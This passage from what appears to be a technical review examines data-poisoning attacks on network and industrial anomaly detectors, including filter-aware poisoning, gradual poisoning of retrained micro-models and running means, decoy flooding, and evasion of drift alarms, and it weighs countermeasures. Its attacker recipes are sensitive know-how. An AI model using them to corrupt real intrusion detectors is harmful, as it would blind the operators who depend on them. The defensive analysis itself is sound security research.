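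Mou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, apply the same idea to time series. On server measurements with anomalies in 3.24% of the training sequences, F1 was 50.1% with RoCA and 43.7% with a version that ignores contamination. When they added up to seven times the original number of anomalies, average F1 was 54% with RoCA and 41% with that version, though they did not repeat those runs.

RoCA also raised F1 from 15.8% to 21.1% on SWaT and from 4.3% to 14.5% on WADI, a similar dataset from a water-distribution testbed. These gains are harder to interpret because the paper lists no anomalies in either training set. Mou and colleagues suspect the sets contain unlabeled noise, but the extra loss may just help the network learn. On a cleaner collection, RoCA did slightly worse than the version that ignores contamination.

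Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated One-class Classification for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection*, object to both removing suspected anomalies and labeling them as anomalies. They argue that contamination also biases the model that selects the suspected items, and that this model may select normal items near the boundary, which are especially informative. Their detector gives less weight to items on which its predictions are uncertain, and creates its examples of anomalies by distorting normal data. This avoids treating a doubtful item as a known attack, but a network may make confident predictions on poisoned items that it has seen many times.

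### Poison designed to pass the filter

Almost all of these tests use anomalies that were not designed to get past a filter. The experimenters mix a random sample of defective products, images from another class or recorded attacks into the training data. For the tests on 30 tabular data sets, Qiu and colleagues also added random noise to the anomalies, which spreads them out. The 2026 SWaT benchmark includes a harder case that uses the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. But it does not optimize them against any detector, and it sets the alarm thresholds with clean, labeled data.

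In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks on supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled examples, that take the filter into account. With only 3% poisoned data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The attacks evaded filters that used nearest neighbors, training loss or the main directions of variation in the data. Many earlier attacks failed against the same filters because their designers had not accounted for filtering.

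The result doesn't apply directly to anomaly sensors. Koh and colleagues measured overall error in two-class classification, while an attacker who poisons a sensor may want it to accept only one attack. That is a smaller change, but the attacker can't make it with false labels. Both settings use the same kinds of filter, however, and removing ordinary anomalies doesn't show that a filter can stop an attacker who knows how it works.

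Such an attacker can repeat the same content, which makes it easy to learn, lowers its loss and gives it close neighbors. The attacker can also exploit a fixed quota by sending decoys. Suppose a site has 10,000 legitimate items and always drops the 5% with the highest scores, and an attacker adds 100 poison items that score high enough to be dropped. If the attacker also sends about 530 junk items that score even higher, the junk fills the quota and the poison stays. A second round of filtering would remove the poison if it still scored high, along with about 400 legitimate items. None of the tests described here includes decoys.

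Later certified defenses, such as the partition voting of Levine and Feizi, do not need to recognize poisoned data. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they could certify half of the test images only against changes to less than 1% of the training set, while Koh and colleagues used 3% poisoned data.

There is little direct evidence for network traffic. In July 2026, Kamiguchi and Nishio still considered LOE the state of the art for contaminated training data, but noted that researchers had not designed or evaluated such methods specifically for network intrusion detection. Bopeto's tests in November added several sets of network attacks, though again with randomly sampled contamination.

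A site can also leave the poisoned detector as it is and correct its output. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) combines the detector's score for each new item with other evidence, which can come from a general image model, a classical outlier detector or expert knowledge. The method needs neither the training data nor an estimate of the contamination fraction, so it would suit a site that has already discarded its traffic. Its value against deliberate poisoning would depend on whether the attacker can influence the source of the evidence. Attack signatures are harder to influence than an outlier detector fitted to the same traffic, but they cover only known attacks.

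## Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep retraining

The defenses described so far clean a training set before or during a single round of training. But models go out of date, so sites have to retrain them. An attacker who can't get an attack past the current model may then be able to change the model in small steps.

Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues measured the effect of not retraining by comparing a fixed sanitized Anagram model of www1 with one that they kept rebuilding. Over the original 500 hours, the two performed similarly, with false positive rates of 0.61% and 0.62% and detection rates of 94.68% and 98.37%. They then tested both models on traffic from the same site collected months apart. Both alert rates jumped at first, but the rebuilt model's rate then fell below 1%, while the fixed model's stayed at about 7%. At the volume of www1's earlier test traffic, a 7% rate would produce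 more than 540 alerts an hour.

This is good evidence that sensors need updates. But an alert rate counts every flagged packet, whether or not it is an attack. A model that had learned to treat an attack as normal would also raise fewer alerts.

### Rolling micro-models

The updated sensor keeps the 25 most recent micro-models, which together cover about 75 hours. When a slice closes, the sensor trains a new micro-model on it and drops the oldest one. The 25 micro-models then vote on the traffic they were trained on, and the sensor builds a new sanitized model from the packets that pass. It also recalculates the vote threshold each time.

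On www1, an update took a little over six minutes, which is fast enough for slices of two or three hours. The site has to store the raw traffic of the last 25 slices, but this takes only about 275 MB, at about 11 MB of requests per slice. Updating didn't help on lists, where detection was already at 100% and the false positive rate doubled from 0.13% to 0.26%.

The scheme is weak against repetition because each new micro-model trains on the raw traffic of its slice, including packets that the vote then removes. If an attacker sends the same packet in every three-hour slice, 24 of the 25 micro-models flag it at first, and the vote keeps it out of the sanitized model. But with each slice, one more micro-model learns the packet as normal. At *V* = 0.35, the packet passes the vote when 17 of the 25 accept it, which takes 51 hours.

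The table gives the time for other thresholds, assuming that the weights are equal and each threshold stays constant. The last column gives the time with 100 micro-models.

| *V* | Supporters needed out of 25 | Time until the attack passes | Time with 100 micro-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 14 | 42 hours | 165 hours |
| 0.35 | 17 | 51 hours | 195 hours |
| 0.15 | 22 | 66 hours | 255 hours |
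| 0.02 | 25 | 75 hours | 294 hours |

The site could train micro-models only on packets that pass the vote. That would stop the attack from gaining votes, but it would also stop the sensor from learning any new page that differs enough from the old ones, because such a page also starts with no votes.

Rolling updates have one advantage over a fixed model: old poison eventually drops out. If the attacker stops sending the packet, the micro-models that accept it age out, and at *V* = 0.35 the sensor starts flagging the attack again after about 27 hours. To keep the attack accepted, the attacker has to poison 17 of every 25 slices, which takes between five and six packets a day.

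An attacker can poison the detector much faster by splitting the attack up, as in the first section's example of gradual poisoning. At Anagram's 40% alarm threshold, an attacker can get 1,000 new n-grams past every micro-model by sending three packets of 1,000 n-grams each, with about two thirds of the n-grams in each packet copied from popular pages. The attack then takes one update instead of 17, unless its n-grams also appear in a packet that the vote removes.

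Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues concede that they "cannot distinguish between a legitimate change and a long-lasting attack." In their view, no method that uses only the site's own traffic can tell the two apart if the attacker introduces changes as slowly as legitimate ones occur.

### Dragging a running mean

For sensors that store averages, one can calculate how much effort gradual poisoning takes. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simple detector that accepts any item within a distance *r* of the mean of its training data and updates this mean, or center, after each item.

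The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its training data, can add items but not change existing ones, and initially supplies all the new data. The attacker's best move is to place each item exactly on the detector's boundary, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts the item, its center moves slightly toward the attack, and the boundary moves with it.

How far the center moves depends on what the detector forgets. If it remembers everything and started with *n* items, each new item has less influence than the last. If it keeps a fixed number *n* and drops a random old item for each new one, every attack item moves the center by *r*/*n* on average. After *i* attack items, the shift *D*, measured in units of *r*, is

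$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right) \ \text{(growing average)}, \qquad D = \frac{i}{n} \ \text{(fixed window, on average)}$$

Moving the center by *D* therefore takes at least *n*(*e*<sup>*D*</sup> − 1) items with a growing average and about *nD* with a fixed window. The table shows results for *n* = 1,000, and its last column is for a window that always drops the oldest item, as the rolling micro-models do.

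| Shift of the center | Growing average | Window, random item dropped | Window, oldest item dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 5*r* | 147,413 | 5,000 | about 2,670 |

The attacker's progress is roughly linear under both window rules, and Kloft and Laskov treat the rules as essentially equivalent. But over long distances, the attack is nearly twice as fast when the oldest item is dropped, because the legitimate items, which slow the center's movement, leave the window first. The early poison leaves next, while the newer poison further out remains.

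The exponential growth in the effort needed to poison a growing average matters only for distant attacks. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 classes of real web exploits against a detector trained on HTTP requests. The exploits lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the boundary, where all three rules give almost the same protection. They also simulated poisoning with 250 training requests and another rule, which drops the item most similar to the new one. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the training requests.

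### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

On a real site, legitimate traffic keeps pulling the center back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the items. Each attack item pushes the center outward by *r*/*n*, and each legitimate item pulls it back, on average, by 1/*n* of its distance from where it started. The two effects balance when the expected shift reaches

$$\frac{r\nu}{1-\nu}$$

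An attacker with 1% of the traffic can therefore move the center by only about 0.01*r*, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 5*r* would take 83% of the traffic. For the 20 exploit classes, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov tested the 15.2% figure in a simulation, where the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%, consistent with the formula.

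Those shares would be hard to reach on a busy site but easy on a quiet one. At the rates in the Columbia test traffic, an attacker supplying 5.5% of all packets would have to send about 450 an hour to www1 but only 15 an hour to lists.

The bound also assumes that the average of legitimate traffic stays constant and that the detector keeps learning from all of that traffic, even after the center has moved. If the detector learns only from items it accepts, it starts to reject some legitimate items as the center shifts, which increases the attacker's share of the remaining data. In the model, every legitimate item lies within *r* of the original center, so once the center has moved by more than 2*r*, the detector rejects them all and the attacker controls everything it learns.

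Kloft and Laskov prevent this by returning the detector to a safe earlier state and stopping its updates if the false positive rate exceeds α. If α is 0.5% and the attacker sends 5% of the traffic, the bound rises only from 0.053*r* to 0.058*r*.

### Frog-boiling

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues tested small poisoning steps on a running network coordinate system. Such a system gives each computer a position on a virtual map so that the distance between two positions predicts the network delay between the computers. Each computer regularly asks others for their positions and adjusts its own. To block false reports, it compares each new report with earlier accepted ones by Mahalanobis distance and rejects outliers.

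The attackers started with plausible positions and moved them slightly further in each report, usually by a step equivalent to two milliseconds. In a network of several hundred machines, the median error of the predicted delays was 11% without attackers. With 5% attackers, it reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours. The filter seems not to have helped. After 500 minutes with 11% attackers, the error was 25%, compared with 23% when attackers reported random positions to a system without a filter.

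The attack clearly succeeded in the end, but the figures for how fast it works are inconsistent. In a separate test with 11% attackers, steps of one or two milliseconds had no visible effect for four hours, and steps of five or ten milliseconds took two hours to have one.

The attack did far more damage than the running-mean formula would suggest when 5% of the computers are attackers, probably because honest computers passed the error on. A computer that accepts a false position moves, then truthfully reports its new position to others. The formula's assumption is more realistic for a website's sensor, because visitors don't change their requests when the sensor shifts.

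In a longer paper with the same main title, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues also defeated two stronger defenses, one that used trusted computers to set the filter's parameters and another that had witnesses vouch for each position. They argue that the attack applies to any such system, because network conditions change and every system has to accept some movement.

Gradual poisoning also works against traffic detectors built on principal component analysis. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that it needs much less injected traffic than abrupt poisoning and only moderately more time.

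### Industrial detectors that resisted

Gradual poisoning doesn't always work. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked an autoencoder that monitors physical readings, such as the water level in a tank, and retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls some of the sensors and knows everything about the detector. For example, they might want to report a low water level while the tank overflows.

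One poisoning method moves the readings step by step from normal values toward the attack. A second calculates which false readings would change the retrained network most. Both worked on artificial data, but only for a few types and sizes of attack. On the SWaT water-treatment data, the detector resisted all ten relevant attacks.

The likely reason is that these attacks have to satisfy several conditions at once. Every poisoned reading must pass the current detector, and the retrained detector must accept the final attack without raising alarms on normal data. Physical readings also depend on one another, so a false water level may not fit the pump and valve readings.

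Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that both methods were effective on artificial and real industrial data. The detector's resistance in the first study therefore does not guarantee resistance in general. The second method retrains the detector after adding each poisoned sample. If the next sample would raise an alarm, the method returns to the last sample that passed and takes a smaller step.

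### Damage that appears all at once

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes a model over many updates, making it extremely sensitive to one particular batch of data while keeping its accuracy almost the same. The attack is designed so that a site can't detect the gradual poisoning by watching for a slow decline in the model's performance.

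In the most dramatic result, a single update on unpoisoned data cut an image classifier's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%, after 1,000 updates in which the attacker prepared the model. But this was a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker altered the model updates that clients send. When the attacker could change only the training images, the final update typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

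The second case is closer to a network sensor, since outsiders can send packets but can't edit the model. Although the classifier had labels and the attacker aimed to ruin its overall accuracy rather than hide one attack, the result shows that a model can pass a performance check after every update while an attacker is preparing it to fail.

### Drift alarms

Drift detectors raise an alarm when new data differs from old data, so they might catch gradual poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows which changes are missed by detectors that compare a recent window of data with a reference window.

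If both windows slide forward together, the detector misses any change that repeats once per window length. With two adjacent one-day windows, an attacker could send poison at three o'clock every morning, and every window would contain the same amount. A slow trend can also go undetected in practice, because neighboring windows are always nearly alike.

A detector that compares recent data with a fixed reference window is much harder to evade. With unlimited data and an exact measure of difference, it misses a change only if the change repeats with a period equal to the length of the recent window and has the same average as the reference. If the reference contains no attack data, the average amount of attack data must be zero, so the attacker can't add any undetected. With real samples, however, 100 attack packets among 2.3 million would be far too few for a statistical test to detect, though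 they are more than enough to poison Anagram.

Drift alarms may also be an unreliable sign of poisoning. In *Online AutoML* (2026), the number of alarms under poisoning varied widely with the classifier, the type of attack and the share of poisoned data.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that a drift detector sometimes makes an attack harder. In their setup, a classifier labels programs as malicious or harmless, and a person examines the 500 programs that a drift detector ranks as most unusual, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

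Adding more poison didn't always help the attacker. The poisoned samples were harmless programs with a hidden trigger added, and one detector learned to place programs with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones. With enough poison, malware carrying the trigger therefore looked more unusual, and the attack succeeded less often. The 500 programs were about 8% of the month's total in one data set and about 12% in the other. On www1, checking 8% of packets would mean checking about 620 an hour, which a network site could do only with an automatic check such as the shadow sensor.

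### Limiting what each update can do

The simplest countermeasure is to limit how much the model can change in one update. Pang and colleagues tested this by limiting the size of each contribution to the model. Making the limit 100 times stricter kept accuracy at 80.98% after the attack that otherwise reduced it to 27.66%, but tight limits also slowed normal learning.

Capping how far an average can move has the same problem. Suppose a site lets the center move by at most 0.05*r* a day. An attacker would need 100 days to move it by 5*r*, but only four days to move it by 0.18*r*, which was enough for every exploit in Kloft and Laskov's test. The center would take 20 days to adjust to a legitimate change of *r*, and the sensor would flag some of the new traffic throughout.

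Small changes can also accumulate without triggering an alert. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* suggests an alert when a key feature changes by more than 20%, but five successive increases of 19% would more than double the feature without triggering one. A cap on new content is even less useful for Anagram, because an attack with 1,000 new n-grams adds less than 0.1% to a model of 1.16 million n-grams.

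### Keeping an old model for comparison

Comparing the current model with an old trusted one can show how far many small changes have moved it. Hinder and colleagues' result supports this comparison, which also works for Anagram if the site compares how the two models classify individual packets. If the old model flags a packet that the new one accepts, the new model must have learned something since.

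Most packets on which the old and updated models disagree will probably be legitimate. The alert rates in the 2009 study imply that the models would disagree on at least 6% of the later traffic, or about 465 packets an hour at www1's earlier volume. The shadow sensor could check these packets, but it would clear harmless ones that contain attack bytes. The old model also has to be clean, which is hard to verify without labels.

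A site can reduce false alarms from predictable changes by choosing the right window length. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by comparing adjacent windows of pressure data. One-day windows flagged every weekend as a change, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. But a weekly comparison also misses poison that repeats every week.

### Longer windows

A longer window slows down both repeated poison and legitimate new content. With 100 micro-models at *V* = 0.35, both would be delayed by more than eight days. An update would take about 25 minutes instead of six, which is still manageable. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues point out in *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems* that micro-models can delay updates when traffic changes quickly relative to the length of a slice.

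A longer window only delays the poisoning of a running mean. The limit *r*ν/(1 − ν) doesn't depend on *n*, so an attacker who sends 16% of the traffic can eventually move the mean as far with a window of a million items as with one of a thousand. A long memory can also retain poison that a shorter one would discard. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that replays old data to avoid forgetting earlier behavior, and acknowledges that this makes it more sensitive to poisoning.

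### Holding back updates for review

Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for, say, 24 hours and checking the false positive rate before the model learns from the data. Abstractions Lab recommends that an analyst approve large changes and that the site keep earlier versions so it can undo a bad update.

The delay does little harm, but the check can stop updates just when the sensor needs them. Kloft and Laskov found in their experiment that 0.5% was a reasonable limit for the false positive rate. When traffic changed in the 2009 study, the alert rates of both models rose far above that. If most of those alerts were false, this rule would have stopped the model from updating, and the alerts would have continued until someone approved the change.

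The check can also miss a careful attack. In their experiment, Kloft and Laskov estimated the false-alarm rate from 500 requests known to be harmless, so a limit of 0.5% corresponds to two or three false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues' attack requires that the poisoned detector raise no alarms on normal data, so it would pass any check based on false alarms.

### Robust estimates within each window

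A site can also replace the mean of each window with a robust estimate such as the median. Suppose legitimate readings follow a normal distribution, the sensor accepts anything within 2.5 standard deviations of the center, and the attacker supplies 10% of the data. The attacker can then shift the mean by up to 0.28 standard deviations and the median by up to 0.14. The limit for the median holds in every window, wherever the poisoned readings lie, so the attacker gains nothing by gradually moving them further out.

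This protection again depends on the sensor continuing to learn from legitimate traffic. It also delays adaptation, because the median resists sudden legitimate changes as well as poison. If readings move to a new level, the median stays close to the old one until about half the window is new, which takes roughly 38 hours with a 75-hour window. If the sensor trains only on readings it accepts and the new level lies outside the boundary, it never adapts. An attacker who supplies most of the accepted readings can still approach that level in small steps.
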